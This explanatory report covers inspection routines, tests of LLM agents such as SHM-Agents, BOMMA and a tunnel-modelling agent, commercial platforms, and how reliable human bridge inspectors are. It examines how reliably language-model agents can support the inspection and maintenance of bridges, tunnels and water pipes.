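# Language-model agents for inspecting and maintaining bridges and other civil infrastructure: reliability and human oversight

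## How bridges are looked after, and what a language-model agent does

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, plans a series of steps, calls other programs or devices, and uses the results to choose what to do next. Researchers and a few companies now propose such agents for maintaining bridges, tunnels, dams and pipes. The agents would read inspection reports, direct drones, analyze sensor data and suggest repairs. Whether an owner can trust an agent depends on the task it takes over, and most of these tasks are part of a routine that engineers established long before the software existed.

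That routine covers a very large number of structures. The United States had 624,193 highway bridges longer than 20 feet in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highway Bridges* (2026). Of these, 43.7% were in good condition, 49.6% in fair condition and 6.7% (41,685 bridges) in poor condition. Owners had closed about 3,600 and put weight limits on another 62,000. Since 2012, the number in poor condition has fallen from 57,049 and the number in good condition has fallen by about 14,000, while the number in fair condition has grown. Chen and Zhang (2024) report in *Revolutionizing Bridge Operation and Maintenance with LLM-based Agents* that China had 1,079,300 highway bridges at the end of 2023, and that many structures there have reached the middle or late part of their service life.

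### One bridge through one cycle

Bridge 15558X carries North Hanley Road in Missouri over a street, a railway and a creek. It is the worked example in *Specifications for the National Bridge Inventory* (2022), the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) manual that sets out how agencies must report bridge data. The bridge is fairly ordinary, with four spans of hollow concrete slab followed by three spans of concrete deck on nine lines of steel beams.

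In the example, a team leader began the routine inspection on 17 March 2016 and finished the next day. The inspection covered every part of the bridge by eye, with a ladder and a camera on a pole for places that were hard to reach and an infrared camera as a supplement. Photographs of the bridge show cracks across the deck, reinforcing bars exposed where concrete has broken off the underside of the slab, rust on the ends of the steel beams, bearings partly locked by rust, and a torn seal in a deck joint. The team leader's supervisor reviewed the results on 25 March, and they were entered in the agency's database the same day. The next inspection was due in March 2018. The usual maximum interval in the United States is 24 months, though states must inspect some bridges more often and can ask FHWA to allow up to 48 months for others.

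Inspectors summarize their findings as condition ratings from 0 to 9. They rate the deck, which carries the traffic; the superstructure, which holds up the deck; and the substructure, the piers and end supports that transfer the load to the ground.

| Rating | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Excellent | Isolated flaws inherent in the material or in normal construction |
| 8 | Very good | Some inherent flaws |
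| 7 | Good | Minor defects in some places |
| 6 | Satisfactory | Minor defects that are widespread, or moderate ones that are isolated |
| 5 | Fair | Some moderate defects, with no effect on strength or performance |
| 4 | Poor | Widespread moderate or isolated major defects that affect strength or performance |
| 3 | Serious | Major defects with a serious effect; usually calls for closer monitoring, load limits or repair |
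| 2 | Critical | Major defects and a severely compromised component; usually needs frequent monitoring, significant load limits or repair to stay open |
| 1 | Imminent failure | Bridge closed because of this component; repair may reopen it |
| 0 | Failed | Bridge closed and beyond repair; only replacement restores service |

FHWA applies the scale to another bridge's deck, 270 feet long and 40 feet wide. Fine cracks cross it every three to five feet, and these count as inherent. Three areas of broken or badly patched concrete, of about 40, 100 and 130 square feet, count as moderate defects, though together they cover only 2.5% of the surface. Any one of them alone would be an "isolated moderate" defect and fit a 6, but the three together amount to "some moderate defects", so the deck gets a 5. The rating depends heavily on words like "isolated" and "some", which not all inspectors interpret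 the same way.

The next step down can require more than a written description. A defect is major when it affects strength or performance, and the FHWA definition requires a structural or hydraulic review to establish that. For example, a photograph can show a hole in a beam, but engineers need a calculation to determine whether the hole weakens it.

FHWA's *Tables of Frequently Requested NBI Information* (NBI is the National Bridge Inventory, the federal database) classify a bridge by its lowest component rating: good at 7 or above, fair at 5 or 6, and poor at 4 or below. A bridge with ratings of 7, 7 and 4 is therefore poor. A poor rating does not by itself mean a bridge is unsafe. Maryland had 24 poor bridges among the 2,574 on its state system in 2026. The state's policy is to close any bridge that becomes unsafe, according to the Maryland State Highway Administration's *"Poor" Rated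 Bridges* (2026).

Condition ratings describe deterioration. How heavy a truck the bridge can bear is a separate matter, and a registered professional engineer takes responsibility for that calculation, the load rating. Leaving out the safety factors, it comes to this:

rating factor = (capacity of the member − effect of the bridge's own weight) ÷ effect of the truck

A factor below 1 means the truck is too heavy. Suppose a beam has a capacity of 1,000 units, the bridge's own weight uses 600 and the truck adds 500. The factor is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. If rust then reduces the beam's capacity by a tenth, the factor drops to 300 ÷ 500, or 0.6. The 10% loss of strength cuts the capacity left for traffic by a quarter, because the bridge's own weight still uses 600 units. Engineers therefore normally revisit the load rating when they find a defect that may affect strength.

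On the North Hanley Road bridge, the load rating factors for seven standard legal trucks range from 0.74 down to 0.43, so the agency posts weight limits of 15, 25 or 30 tons depending on the type of truck. Such a limit does not necessarily reflect decay, and FHWA does not treat it as a defect when an old bridge was designed for lighter trucks. An engineer may also set a load rating by documented judgement instead of calculation, for example on a 1910 concrete bridge with no surviving plans. A person or program that takes a rating factor from the database should therefore also take the neighbouring field that records the method.

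Each spring the states send their bridge data to FHWA, which finalizes the year's inventory by mid-June. Iowa's submission has 116 data fields for each bridge, according to Iowa DOT's *2025 Bridge Report* (2025). ARTBA (2025), the trade association of American road builders, points out that repairs can take a while to show up in the inventory because most bridges are inspected only every two years.

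Owners then choose which repairs to make, and they rarely have enough money for all of them. In Indiana, engineers estimate that locally owned bridges need about $580 million a year to reach a good state of repair. These bridges get about $67 million, according to IPM's *Engineers give Indiana infrastructure a D+ amid warnings of aging systems* (2026). Nationally, ARTBA counts 220,295 bridges in need of repair or replacement and estimates the cost at $467 billion. ARTBA's members would do the work, and its count is more than five times the number of poor bridges, so the count is better read as the repairs the industry would like to see than as the number of dangerous bridges.

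There is a financial case for working on bridges in fair condition before the worst ones. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* notes that a bridge in fair condition costs less to preserve than one in poor condition, and that replacement costs even more. At the national average of $393 per square foot for major routes in FHWA's *Bridge Replacement Unit Costs 2025*, a new bridge with a deck of 270 by 40 feet would cost about $4.2 million. A new joint seal costs a tiny fraction of that and keeps salty water off the steel below. After the repair, an inspector checks the work, the agency updates its records, and the cycle starts again.

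### What management software and sensors add

A bridge management system is software that stores an agency's bridge drawings, inspection results, and records of past work and costs. It also forecasts the bridges' condition. For each part of a bridge, the database holds the quantity in each of four condition states, from sound to severe. On North Hanley Road, 7,431 of the 14,462 square feet of deck on the steel spans are in the best state and the rest are in the second. If 5% of the sound area drops to the second state each year, about 4,450 square feet will still be sound after ten years without treatment. The system does similar calculations for thousands of bridges, adds prices, and compares programmes of work that fit the budget.

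Agencies began to replace paper records with bridge management software in the 1980s; the best-known early system was the American Pontis. Chen and Zhang stress that the aim is to get the most economic benefit for society from limited money, not to keep every bridge in top condition. A repair that looks wrong for one bridge can therefore be right for the network, and a list of recommendations is hard to judge without knowing what other work needed the same money.

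Sensors can collect data during the two years between inspections. Structural health monitoring uses measurements of strain, vibration, tilt, movement, temperature or wind to judge a structure's condition over time. The Tsing Ma suspension bridge in Hong Kong has more than 350 sensors, but most ordinary highway bridges have none.

Software has to infer damage from a change between two states of the bridge, because no sensor measures damage directly. For example, the natural frequency of a simple span varies with the square root of the ratio of its stiffness to its mass, so a 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by only about 5%. A change in temperature can shift the frequency by a similar amount. Detecting a change is the easiest task, and it gets progressively harder to locate the damage, identify its type and judge its severity.

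### Why one broken part can bring down a bridge

In December 1967 the Silver Bridge fell into the Ohio River and 46 people died. One steel bar had fractured in the chains that held up the deck, and no other part could carry its load. In response, Congress ordered national bridge inspection standards the following year.

Engineers call a bridge fracture-critical when the failure of a single steel member in tension could bring down a span or the whole structure. Tension matters because it can drive a crack right through steel, whereas members under compression do not usually fail that way. The load must also have no other route to the ground. Most truss bridges with two main trusses are fracture-critical, as are bridges on two steel girders. The steel spans at North Hanley Road are not, because they have nine lines of beams, and if one beam broke, those beside it could pick up much of its load.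 The owner might well have to close the road, but a collapse would be unlikely.

A fracture-critical design is not unsafe in itself, but its critical members, which federal rules now call nonredundant steel tension members, need hands-on inspection. The same two-inch crack can be a repair item on one bridge and an emergency on another, depending on whether the cracked member is nonredundant. An inspector needs the drawings to determine this, because a close-up photograph will not show it. The ratings also leave out some dangers, such as the container ship collision that brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024.

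### Tunnels, dams, railways and pipes

Other structures need the same kind of care, but inspectors have different evidence to work from. A tunnel's lining can leak or crack, its fans, lights and fire systems also need upkeep, and close inspection usually means shutting a lane. Engineers monitor dams for seepage, water pressure and slow movement, often with permanent instruments, because a failure can flood people far downstream. Railways need much more frequent checks, many of them made by measuring cars, because small errors in track position can derail a train. Water pipes are the hardest to see. Excavators in Pennsylvania still dig up hundred-year-old pipes made from hollow logs, according to WPSU's *Aging water, transportation systems pull Pennsylvania's infrastructure grade down to a 'C-'* (2026). Owners of buried pipes have to rely on leak records, cameras and sound, so an agent that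 does well on bridge reports has shown little about how well it would handle pipes.

### The same bridge with an agent

According to Chen and Zhang, an agent must be able to understand language and images and to call tools. A tool here is any program, database or device the agent can use, such as a crack detector, a structural model or a drone controller. The agent is built around a language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Everything the model produces, including its plans, is text.

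Suppose an engineer asks the model which repairs the North Hanley Road bridge needs before its next inspection, and in what order. The model first writes a plan to find the latest inspection report, look up the load rating, examine the photographs of the joints and bearings, and price the work.

The agent then starts calling tools. For each call, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The first call is probably retrieval, in which a search program ranks passages from stored documents by how closely they match the question and passes the best few to the model, so that it can base its answer on what the inspector wrote. Another call fetches the lowest load rating factor, 0.43, and a third runs a defect detector on the photographs.

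Now the model reads the results and may change the plan. The passages mention a torn joint seal, rusty beam ends and stuck bearings. Water leaking through a joint runs onto the beam ends and bearings, so a capable agent would connect the three problems. It might also make an unplanned call for the date of the load rating, to see whether the engineer did the calculation before or after the rust appeared. Unlike a conventional program, which runs steps its programmer fixed in advance, an agent chooses its steps as it goes. This flexibility is its appeal, but it also means that one good run does not guarantee the next.

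Finally, it recommends replacing the seal, then cleaning and painting the beam ends and freeing the bearings, and having an engineer recheck the load rating. The recommendation would read just as smoothly if the search had returned the 2014 report instead of the 2016 one.

### Four roles that are easy to confuse

An agent on this bridge could be doing any of four jobs, and they call for different amounts of trust.

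Analysing data means computing something from records or measurements, such as the area of broken concrete or the lowest of three ratings. Another program can usually check the result. Describing condition means judging what state a part is in, for example by rating a deck 5. Recommending an action also requires weighing cost, traffic and the repairs other bridges need, so two competent engineers can agree on the rating and still disagree about the repair. Taking an action means changing something outside the conversation, by issuing a work order or closing a lane, for example.

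The boundaries between these roles are easy to cross without noticing. At the bottom of the rating scale, describing a bridge's condition overlaps with acting on it, since a rating of 1 means that the bridge is closed. An agent that flies a drone to collect pictures is taking a physical action, even if its owner bought it for analysis. The same model can also hold different roles in two agencies. If it can only read the inventory, it can suggest a new weight limit, but if it can also write to the inventory, it can change the recorded limit that other staff rely on. Chen and Zhang would like every bridge to have an agent as its "personal assistant", a title that would fit all four roles. The list of connected tools, and what each one permits, is therefore a better guide to an agent's role than the product's name.

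## Reading a proposed system: what it does and what its tests measured

An owner can tell from an agent's tools what it could do to a bridge, but not how well it would do it. To judge that, the owner usually has to start from a percentage in a research paper or sales document, which is useful only if the owner also knows which tasks the agent attempted and what counted as success. Two 2026 bridge agents from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China illustrate this. Their developers report a score above 95% for each, but neither score measures whether the agent judged a bridge correctly.

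### SHM-Agents: ten demonstrations on one bridge

Engineers who monitor a large bridge use many specialist programs for tasks such as cleaning up sensor data, finding the bridge's natural frequencies and estimating fatigue. The programs often need data in different formats, and each takes time to learn. *SHM-Agents* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lets an engineer ask for a result in ordinary language and then runs the necessary programs in order.

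A planning part turns the request into a list of steps. An allocating part sends each step to one of eight specialist parts, which run the programs, use the bridge's documents to answer questions, or write short pieces of code. If a program returns an error that looks fixable, the allocating part rewrites the command and tries again. A summary part then writes the answer for the user. The system uses GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

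The test bridge is a six-lane cable-stayed bridge in China. It has eleven acceleration sensors, a device that weighs passing vehicles, and a finite element model, which divides the structure into small pieces to calculate forces and movements. Bao and colleagues present ten dialogues about the bridge. In one, the user asks for the fatigue damage from half an hour of traffic. The agent generates the traffic from a model of past vehicle loads, then passes it to the fatigue program. In another, the agent reports a failure probability of 0.18% and a reliability index of 2.91. The index expresses the same probability on a scale where higher is safer. The two figures agree, but nothing in the dialogue shows that they are right for this bridge.

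In the paper's limitations section, Bao and colleagues put the system's "operational accuracy" with GPT-4o above 95%. They don't report the test set, the number of attempts or how they defined success. The figure might be the share of single commands that ran without an error or the share of whole requests that were completed correctly, and these could be very different.

The ten dialogues are too few to show how reliable the agent is. An agent that succeeded only 80% of the time would still complete ten tasks in a row about one time in nine. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is above 95%, a tester would need about 59 tasks without a failure, and someone other than the developers should pick the tasks. The paper does include one comparison with a known answer. The researchers deliberately damaged some sensor data and plotted the repaired version against the original, but this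 tests one specialist program and not the agent's planning.

The paper's abstract and conclusion are also inconsistent about what the agent can do. The abstract lists damage identification and finite element model updating (adjusting the computer model until it behaves like the real structure) among the tasks performed on the bridge. In the conclusion, Bao and colleagues list both among the algorithms they have yet to implement, although the reliability output refers to an "updated" model. An owner who read only the abstract would expect the agent to find damage, which is probably the ability that matters most.

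The dialogues support the more modest conclusion that a 2024 model could connect existing programs well enough to save an engineer much tedious work, with results as good as those programs.

### BOMMA: choosing the right tool

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test of their agent, BOMMA. Its tools check the quality of sensor data, track vehicles on video, describe damage in photographs, look for hidden damage in sensor readings, warn of failure and look up advice drawn from old inspection reports. A main agent divides up each request and can assign parts to several helper agents at once. BOMMA uses the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

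The test used 3,492 requests from four groups of people:

| Who wrote the requests | Requests needing one tool | Requests needing two to five tools |
|---|---|---|
| People who understood the engineering behind each tool | 612 | 220 |
| People who had read a summary of each tool | 928 | 200 |
| People who knew only the tools' names | 920 | 200 |
| Experienced users with an agreed shorthand | 0 | 412 |
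| Total | 2,460 | 1,032 |

A request counted as a success if BOMMA ran the right tool with the right inputs and got a result back. On requests for a single tool, it succeeded 85.37% of the time (about 2,100 of 2,460). The rate for the vehicle-tracking tool was only 58.26% (141 of 242), and that tool accounted for 101 of the roughly 360 failures.

Requests failed mostly because users left out necessary details. The tool follows each vehicle from camera to camera and attaches the weight that a weighbridge recorded, so users must specify which video and weight records to use. People who knew only the tool's name wrote very short requests without these details, and Luo and colleagues found that almost none of them worked. Sometimes the agent found the right tool but had to stop and ask for the missing information. Once users supplied it, all the failed requests worked.

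The 85.37% figure treats twoouctomes as failures: the agent stops to ask a question, which takes the user a minute, or it runs the tool on the wrong week of video and gives a wrong answer without warning. An owner comparing products should ask for the two counts separately.

The multi-tool requests were harder but scored higher, with a recall of 99.40%, partly because the two figures measure different things. A single-tool request either succeeds or fails, whereas recall for a multi-tool request is the share of the necessary tools that the agent ran, so running four out of five still scores 80%. The mix of users probably also matters. People who knew only the tools' names wrote 37% of the single-tool requests but 19% of the multi-tool ones, and 40% of the multi-tool requests came from experienced users whose shorthand was already in the agent's memory. When one of those users writes "Please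 conduct a routine inspection", the agent only has to look up the fixed set of tools that the phrase stands for.

Luo and colleagues also tested the system without its memory. On the 412 shorthand requests, the share of tools run that were necessary fell by 9.72%, while the share of necessary tools that the agent ran fell by 51.07%. The proportion of requests it handled exactly right fell by 84.05%, and users had to step in 361 more times. Without its memory, the agent mostly left out necessary tools and seldom ran unnecessary ones. Omissions are the more worrying mistake on a bridge, because a "routine inspection" that skips half the checks can still produce a report that looks complete. An agency that installs such a system with an empty memory should expect results well below the published ones at first. It should also recheck the stored shorthand whenever its inspection procedures change.

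BOMMA's other headline figure, 95.35%, measures how similar the agent's explanations of its tools' results were to explanations by the tools' developers. The measure, BERTScore, represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, finds the closest word in the other text and averages how similar the matched words are. Explanations that contradict each other can therefore match closely. For example, almost every word in "The reading at sensor 4 exceeds the limit, so there is damage" has a close match in "The reading at sensor 4 does not exceed the limit, so there is no damage".

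Neither Harbin team tested whether the agent's structural judgement or maintenance decision was right. For example, BOMMA's early-warning tool estimates the risk of failure and recommends closing the bridge when the risk passes a threshold. The agent succeeded in the test if it ran this tool properly, and it would have succeeded even if the bridge should have stayed open. Luo and colleagues refer readers to separate papers for the accuracy of the tools themselves, so an owner would need to read those too.

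Other projects offer even less test evidence. Zia, Valdestilhas and colleagues built an agent that uses a small model, Mistral 7B, to plan inspections of concrete bridges and tunnels, described in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Inspection Planning via Semantically Enriched Knowledge Graphs for Non-Destructive Testing*. They note that no formal benchmark exists for the task and rely on experts' comments to evaluate the agent.

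### Why 95% per step is lower than it sounds

It matters whether the figure for SHM-Agents refers to steps or whole requests, because errors add up over several steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step request succeeds 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. A ten-step request succeeds about 60% of the time. For a five-step request to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

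Feedback between steps can improve these odds a lot. If the agent detects half of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 97.4% of the time, and the five-step request succeeds 88% of the time. If it detects and retries every failed step, the request succeeds almost 99% of the time.

In one of the SHM-Agents dialogues, for example, the plan called for the frequency program to use the original sensor data, but the previous step had found a gap in one channel and filled it, and the allocating part passed on the repaired data instead. Error messages are also easy to act on. A plausible but wrong number in the right format is much harder to catch, because every later step can run on it without an error. All the later results then share the same mistake, so the assumption of independence also fails.

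### A missing load in a tunnel model

Duangsano, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling*, caught an error of this kind. Their agent uses PLAXIS 3D, a commercial program that engineers normally operate by hand, to build computer models that predict how far the ground will sink above a new tunnel. This is design work, not maintenance, but it involves a similar chain of steps. One part of the agent coordinates the others, two build the model and set up the calculation, and a fourth checks the model against the original specification without access to the builders' notes.

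The researchers gave it twelve problems set in typical Bangkok soils. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as its language model, the full system built a model for all twelve problems, taking 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 24.6 minutes for an experienced engineer. The maximum settlement in the agent's models differed from the engineer's by 0.39% on average.

One problem included a load of 20 kilonewtons (about two tonnes) per square metre on the ground surface. In four of the configurations that Duangsano and colleagues tried, the agent missed this load when it read the specification, and the script that builds the model treated the missing entry as no load. The tools reject an input with an invented name but can't detect a missing one. The resulting model looked valid but predicted a settlement of 9.48 mm instead of 10.06 mm. The researchers could spot the faulty models by their size (97,812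 pieces instead of 138,258) because they had a correct model to compare with, which an owner with a new problem would not have.

In normal use, an engineer confirms any value the agent had to assume. The researchers turned this step off for the test, so a working system might do better. Still, every disagreement between the agent's finished models came from a misread specification, so a reviewer with limited time should probably check the values the agent took from the documents before looking at the result.

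The checking part compares each model with its specification, so it cannot detect errors in the specification itself. Engineers describe the width of the sunken area as the tunnel's depth multiplied by a factor, k. For the four tunnels in sand, the agent's models gave a k of about 0.59, whereas measurements in Bangkok suggest about 0.4. The models still passed the check because they matched their specifications. Duangsano and colleagues suspect that the specified soil properties caused the discrepancy.

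### A leak finder that usually declines to answer

A test on water pipes comes much closer to the decision an owner has to make. In *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked when the evidence justifies digging up a street. In their system, ordinary code calculates every number and checks six conditions. A language model reviews the evidence and may add an objection, but it cannot override a failed condition. If the conditions are not met, the system abstains (declines to answer) and passes the case to a person.

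The test simulated 550 events on a network, each a leak, a sensor fault or a surge in demand. The system recommended action 223 times and named the right zone in 214 of those cases. A simpler program that had to answer every time named the right zone for 95 of 300 leaks.

Mu and colleagues replayed 194 repairs from a Chinese city, using the real locations and simulated pressures. The system recommended five digs, and three were in the right district. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The system recommended so few digs because the leaks were small. A typical leak changed the water pressure by the equivalent of 2 mm of water, while the sensor noise was 150 mm. Even with a gauge at all 541 junctions, only five of the leaks would have been detectable above the noise. Measuring the flow into each district worked better. It identified the right district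 for 85 leaks, and knowing the district is enough to send out a crew with listening equipment.

This kind of result is more useful than a single accuracy figure because an owner can see from it how often the system acts, how often it is right when it does, and what happens to the remaining cases. Mu and colleagues have not yet run a trial on live sensor readings, which would be the next step.

The researchers' test of the reviewing model shows that a few words of instruction can greatly change its results. The model caught all 16 sets of evidence that the researchers had corrupted in obvious ways. They then prepared 64 subtler sets, in which each entry passed the listed rules but the entries could not all be true together. The model caught at most two of these. After the researchers added a clause asking it to report any other inconsistency, it caught 49. A test result therefore applies to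 a model and its instructions together, and an owner should ask for a new test when either changes.

*Training-Free Tunnel Defect Inspection and Engineering Interpretation* (2026) similarly restricts the language model, which mainly writes reports from retrieved standards and past cases and does not work out repairs directly from images.

### What a stronger model would change

Language models much stronger than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash now exist, so the published results for SHM-Agents and BOMMA probably understate what the same designs could do today. The tunnel study gives the most direct evidence, because the researchers changed the language model and kept the tools and engineering guidance the same. Anthropic's Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each built all 12 models, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 built none. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna built 11 of 12, 9 of 11 and 6 of 12. Each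 language model had one attempt per problem, and the Haiku result is provisional because the test software changed partway through.

Haiku failed mainly at reading the specification. A stronger model should therefore make fewer mistakes of that kind, though it will still make some. It should also be better at planning and at interpreting short requests. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that missed the surface load. Opus 5 also missed it in one configuration but read it correctly in others.

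Even a capable language model needs to be given local knowledge. The tunnel agent came with 15 files of engineering guidance, such as the properties of Bangkok's soil layers and the project's rules for groundwater. When Duangsano and colleagues removed the files, Opus 5 built no models. In eleven of the twelve cases it stopped at the step of assigning soil materials, because it had no information about which ones the project used. A bridge agency has its own conventions, and someone will have to write them down for any language model it uses.

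Some gaps have little to do with the language model. Better reasoning cannot recover a leak signal far below the sensor noise. Someone still has to write and validate the damage-identification program that SHM-Agents lacks. If a user does not say which week of video to analyse and no record shows it, the agent has to ask.

Using a stronger model in either Harbin system would not show whether its structural judgement is right, because even a BERTScore of 99% would only measure how closely its output resembles an expert's text. To test that judgement, testers need bridges whose condition is known from later close inspection or demolition, including many sound ones. They need to keep these cases from the developers and should run each one several times. To test repair recommendations, they need to compare them with the decisions of independent engineers who had the same records and budget.

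### What owners can already buy

Commercial systems are already on the market, ahead of this evidence. Dynamic Infrastructure (2026), a New York company, launched a platform of "Engineering AI Agents" in January 2026. The platform uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The company says that public agencies and other owners in the United States, Europe and Australia had already used the platform during 2025, and that it had saved engineers thousands of hours and avoided millions of dollars in costs. The launch statement includes no test results.

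Dynamic Infrastructure told Ynetnews that the Arkansas Department of Transportation has chosen its platform for a pilot on about 500 bridges, culverts and drainage systems (*Dynamic Infrastructure wins Arkansas contract to deploy AI analysis*). The platform will produce condition ratings, forecasts and recommended maintenance. The company estimates potential savings of up to $800 million across the state's 40,000 or so similar assets, but Ynetnews notes that nobody had independently verified this figure. It equals 4,000 high-risk sites multiplied by $200,000 for an emergency reconstruction. This assumes that every one of those sites would otherwise fail at the highest cost, and it leaves out the repairs, which would cost $20 million at the company's price of $5,000 each.

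Accounts from owners are harder to find. Suffolk County in New York extended a pilot of an earlier product from one bridge to 74, according to Construction Briefing's *AI technology helps maintain bridges and tunnels* (2020). This suggests the county saw some value in it. In a release from Dynamic Infrastructure, an officer of Netivei Israel, the state company responsible for Israel's intercity roads, spoke of "potentially, saving millions", but this was a hope expressed before the company had used the product.

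The fullest account comes from Oklahoma and concerns a different platform. In IT Brew's *How Oklahoma Department of Transportation got 30 years of inspection records ready* (2026), state official Lance Underwood says staff had been waiting too long for answers about the state's nearly 23,000 bridges. The department and its consultants spent about six months preparing the records, including work on inconsistent formats and human review. Underwood describes the system as "decision support, not decision replacement" and would never let a model be the only basis for a safety-critical conclusion. The account helps estimate the work involved, but it does not measure how often the answers are right.

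In September 2026, Dynamic Infrastructure confirmed a research collaboration with the University of Bath on how AI approaches perform on real infrastructure. Dynamic Infrastructure (2021) compared an older product of the company's with inspections by certified engineers on bridges in Florida, Maryland, Australia and Sweden. It reported that the software detected nearly 91% of true defects and over 99% of those in the two worst condition states. To judge these figures, an owner would also need the false alarm rate, the share of checks on sound parts that wrongly report damage. And if the engineers' inspections define which defects are true, the detection rates don't account for defects that both the engineers and the software missed.

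## Setting the standard of comparison: how reliable human inspection is

Dynamic Infrastructure compared software with certified engineers, a natural choice because an agent would help or replace inspectors. But an owner can learn little from the result without knowing how often inspectors are right. Two large American experiments measured this by sending many inspectors to the same structures.

### How much condition ratings vary

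FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), by Moore, Phares and colleagues, reports on a study of 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies. The inspectors were given the same instructions and tools for ten tasks on seven bridges. Six tasks were routine inspections and two were in-depth inspections at close range. For the last two, they worked in teams and followed their own state's procedures.

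On average, each component received four or five different ratings on the 0 to 9 scale, and no component received more than six. The table shows how 48 inspectors rated the deck of one small concrete bridge. Staff at FHWA's research centre had given the deck a reference rating of 4.

| Rating of the deck | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inspectors | 1 | 0 | 16 | 20 | 9 | 2 |

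In other words, 17 inspectors found the deck poor (4 or below), 29 found it fair and two found it good.

Across all the routine tasks, 42% of ratings matched the reference and 89% were within one point of it. The reference is also a judgement, so the researchers calculated an upper limit on accuracy that doesn't depend on it. If each component has a single correct rating, at most 52% of the inspectors' ratings can have been correct. If two neighbouring ratings both count as correct, the limit is 81%.

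The test conditions may have added to the spread. On one bridge, inspectors had 40 minutes for a job they expected to take 90, and on another they could not use ladders. Still, they said the tasks resembled their normal work and that they put in about the usual effort.

Inspectors also tended to rate good components too low and bad ones too high, so their ratings bunched between 5 and 7. The average rating for the deck in the table was 4.9, almost a point above the reference.

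*Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability*, a 2004 follow-up paper, examines the records behind the ratings, which also varied. In the original study, inspectors took an average of about seven photographs of one bridge, but only four views were common to more than half of the inspectors. An agent that reads inspection reports will have to work from similarly uneven records.

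### Why agreement with one inspector is a weak test

Suppose one agent gives the deck in the table a 4, the same as the reference, and another gives it a 5. A tester compares each agent with an inspector picked at random from the 48. The first agent matches the inspector 33% of the time and the second 42%. If ratings within one point also count as matches, the figures are 75% and 94%. The second agent scores higher on both measures, although it has reported a poor deck as fair.

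Two inspectors picked at random would give this deck the same rating only 31% of the time. An agent that often disagrees with inspectors may therefore be no less reliable than another inspector. If an agent nearly always agrees with them, it may be using a shortcut, such as repeating the rating in the previous report, which would often match because most bridges change little in two years. An agent trained on past ratings would probably also learn inspectors' habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

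It would be fairer to have several inspectors rate each bridge independently, and to report the agent's agreement with them next to their agreement with each other. Averaging nine inspectors cuts the random scatter to a third, from about 0.9 points to 0.3 for this deck. It does nothing about a tendency they all share, so testers also need physical evidence, such as concrete cores or cracks of known size. (The same noise limits how well anyone can forecast a bridge's condition from its past ratings.)

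### Finding cracks at close range

On a fracture-critical bridge, one crack can matter more than the condition rating. In one in-depth inspection task, FHWA had 44 inspectors examine a highway bridge's steelwork up close from a lift. The section they inspected had 174 weld areas, seven of which had crack-like marks between 5 and 30 mm long. The inspectors had 304 chances to report a mark and did so 12 times (3.9%), with all 12 reports coming from seven inspectors.

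The 3.9% figure is weak evidence of how many real cracks inspectors miss, because the marks were probably not real cracks. When the researchers later tested them with dye and magnetic particles, neither method gave any response. Some inspectors may have noticed a mark and rightly dismissed it, though a cautious inspector would have asked for a test of at least some of the marks. On another bridge, the researchers had planted a crack in a small weld, and three of 42 inspectors found it.

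The way inspectors worked seems to explain part of the result. About 40% of them gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. Those who reported the marks tended to get closer to the welds, look from several angles and use a flashlight.

Purdue University ran a better test of crack detection, reported in Campbell and colleagues' *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019). The researchers built a frame about 25 feet above the ground to imitate a steel bridge with two spans and three lines of girders. A wooden deck shaded it, and braces got in the inspectors' way. The main test used 147 painted steel pieces with 70 cracks of known length among them, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches. Most of the cracks came from repeated loading in a laboratory, and the researchers cut the rest with a wire. Thirty inspectors went up in a lift one at a time, and each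 spent about four hours on the painted steel.

On average, the inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best inspector found 60 and the worst found 22. Each also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that did not exist, 90 on average, so only about a third of all reports were right. Some of the false reports were notes of "possible" cracks that needed another test. Noting these is sensible, but following them up costs money. Inspectors who made more false reports did not find more real cracks.

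More experienced inspectors did no better, and if anything did slightly worse. Extra time helped a little. The researchers estimated that an extra hour raised the chance of finding a given crack by about four percentage points.

### Reading a probability-of-detection curve

The chance that an inspection finds a defect depends on the defect's size, and a probability-of-detection curve plots this relationship. Campbell and colleagues fitted such a curve for crack length to 2,100 hit-or-miss results (30 inspectors times 70 cracks). The chance of detection reaches 50% at 1 inch and 90% at 5½ inches.

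Such curves are usually calculated in odds. The odds of finding a crack are 1 to 1 at 1 inch and 9 to 1 at 5½ inches. If each extra inch multiplies the odds by the same factor, that factor is about 1.63, because the lengths differ by 4.5 inches and 1.63^4.5 is about 9. The odds of finding a 3-inch crack are then 1.63², or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance.

The 90% length is usually the more useful of the two for an owner, who wants inspectors to find nearly all cracks before they become dangerous. It is also less certain, because the inspectors differed so much that the researchers could not put a 95% confidence limit on it. Three of the 30 inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones, and without them the 90% length falls to 4½ inches.

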